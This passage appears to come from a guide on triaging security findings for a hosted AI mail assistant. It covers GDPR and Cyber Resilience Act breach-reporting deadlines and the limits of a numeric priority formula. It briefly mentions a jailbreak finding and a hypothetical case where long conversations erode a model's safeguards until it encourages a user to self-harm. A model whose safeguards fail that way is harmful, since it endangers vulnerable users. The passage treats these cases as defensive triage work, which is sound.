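Some deadlines are set by law and apply regardless of a finding's rank in the queue. The two EU laws that matter most for the mail assistant both set reporting deadlines, which usually fall before the repair is finished.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or deliberate destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Under Article 33, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The controller doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but must still document it. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell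 the people affected as well.

A company that sells a hosted assistant to other companies is usually a processor, which handles data on its customers' behalf. It must tell those customers about a breach without undue delay, though the law sets no number of hours for this. The 72-hour deadline applies to the customers. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat a customer as aware of the breach once the processor has told it, so an operator that waits to finish its own investigation also delays its customers' notifications. The operator is itself the controller of data it uses for its own purposes, such as billing records.

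F is a breach as soon as one employee sees personal data from another company. D becomes a breach when an outsider empties a real mailbox, but a researcher's test on his own accounts does not count. E may also be a breach, because the definition includes loss of data, but if the victim restores her appointments in a minute, the operator's customer probably only has to document it. The team therefore needs to search its logs for real victims as soon as it confirms a finding, even if the repair comes later. It should plan time for this search outside the 30 engineer-days.

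In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour notification period to 96 hours and limiting notification to breaches likely to cause a high risk. A team should follow the existing rule unless its lawyers confirm that the change has taken effect.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 started on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe security incidents have the same first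 two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the notification.

The Act applies to a manufacturer's own remote data processing if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. If the operator distributes a phone or desktop app that depends on its servers, those servers count as part of the product. An assistant that people use only through a web browser generally falls outside the Act. A larger provider may still have to report significant incidents under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, where reporting also starts with a 24-hour early warning.

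"Actively exploited" means reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. D triggers the duty once a criminal's email succeeds, but not when a researcher demonstrates it in good faith. F doesn't meet the definition because nobody attacked anything, though it might qualify as a severe incident. Jailbreak C is less clear, because someone who uses it may have full permission to use the product and so may not have "exploited a vulnerability" in the Act's sense. An operator that sees C used in a real attack should ask a lawyer the same day.

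### Would this starve content safety?

If the formula sets priorities, nobody will ever work on finding A, because it is worth one unit per day and new security reports worth far more will arrive every month. People who work on harmful content could fairly object that everything they care about will be neglected too, because harm from words, unlike a leak, usually leaves no trace in logs.

This is the right result for A, but the objection is much stronger for other content findings. Suppose that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards until it encourages a vulnerable user to harm himself. The effect stays in his own session, no data leaks, and the victim is the person who typed the messages. A triager who sorts reports only by whether they affect other users will rank this as low as the swearing chatbot, although a single case could end in a death. The loss per use has to include harm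 to the user who triggers the behaviour, and with an accurate estimate of that harm, such a finding would rank near the top.

A separate budget protects findings whose harm nobody can estimate well. However, the safety team may spend its last week on finding A while the security team runs out of time for finding E. The teams can limit this problem by measuring harm in the same units and comparing their lists once a month, so that they can move working days in either direction. The safety team should still have a guaranteed minimum number of days, because otherwise some leak will seem urgent enough every month to justify taking them.

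### Invented figures and false precision

CERT/CC would probably dislike the formula. CERT/CC argues that numbers help when data is available and people agree on how to measure it, and that vulnerability management meets neither condition. Nobody has measured the harm from a stolen mailbox and a deleted appointment in the same units. A value of 1,900 looks like a result, and people may forget that someone made up the 10,000 used to calculate it.

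The criticism of the figures is correct but matters less for the decision. D's harm would have to be about 14 times smaller than estimated, 711 units instead of 10,000, before D ranked below E. F's harm would have to be about four times smaller before F ranked below D, and even then the team would fix both. A would need 135 times its estimated harm to match E. Errors that large are possible, but a team can consider whether they are plausible without knowing the exact numbers. C's range, however, shows that the formula can't determine its rank.

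Decision trees don't avoid the problem either. F moved from Scheduled to Immediate because of one word, and either result would have looked equally certain in the table. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* describes a pilot study that tested whether analysts reach the same decisions. The analysts were the method's designers, and they rated nine vulnerabilities from a standard set of evidence. Any agreement among them is weak evidence of how other people would answer the method's questions for a language model.

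A team can reduce the risk by writing every estimate as a low and a high figure, rounding both to the nearest power of ten or half of one, and recording who supplied them. If two findings' ranges overlap, the team should treat them as tied and start with the fix that takes less work, unless one finding meets the conditions for the severity floor. The team should keep the figures to itself, because a customer told that his leaked mailbox was worth 100 units would learn nothing useful, and the team would have to defend a number it never believed was exact.
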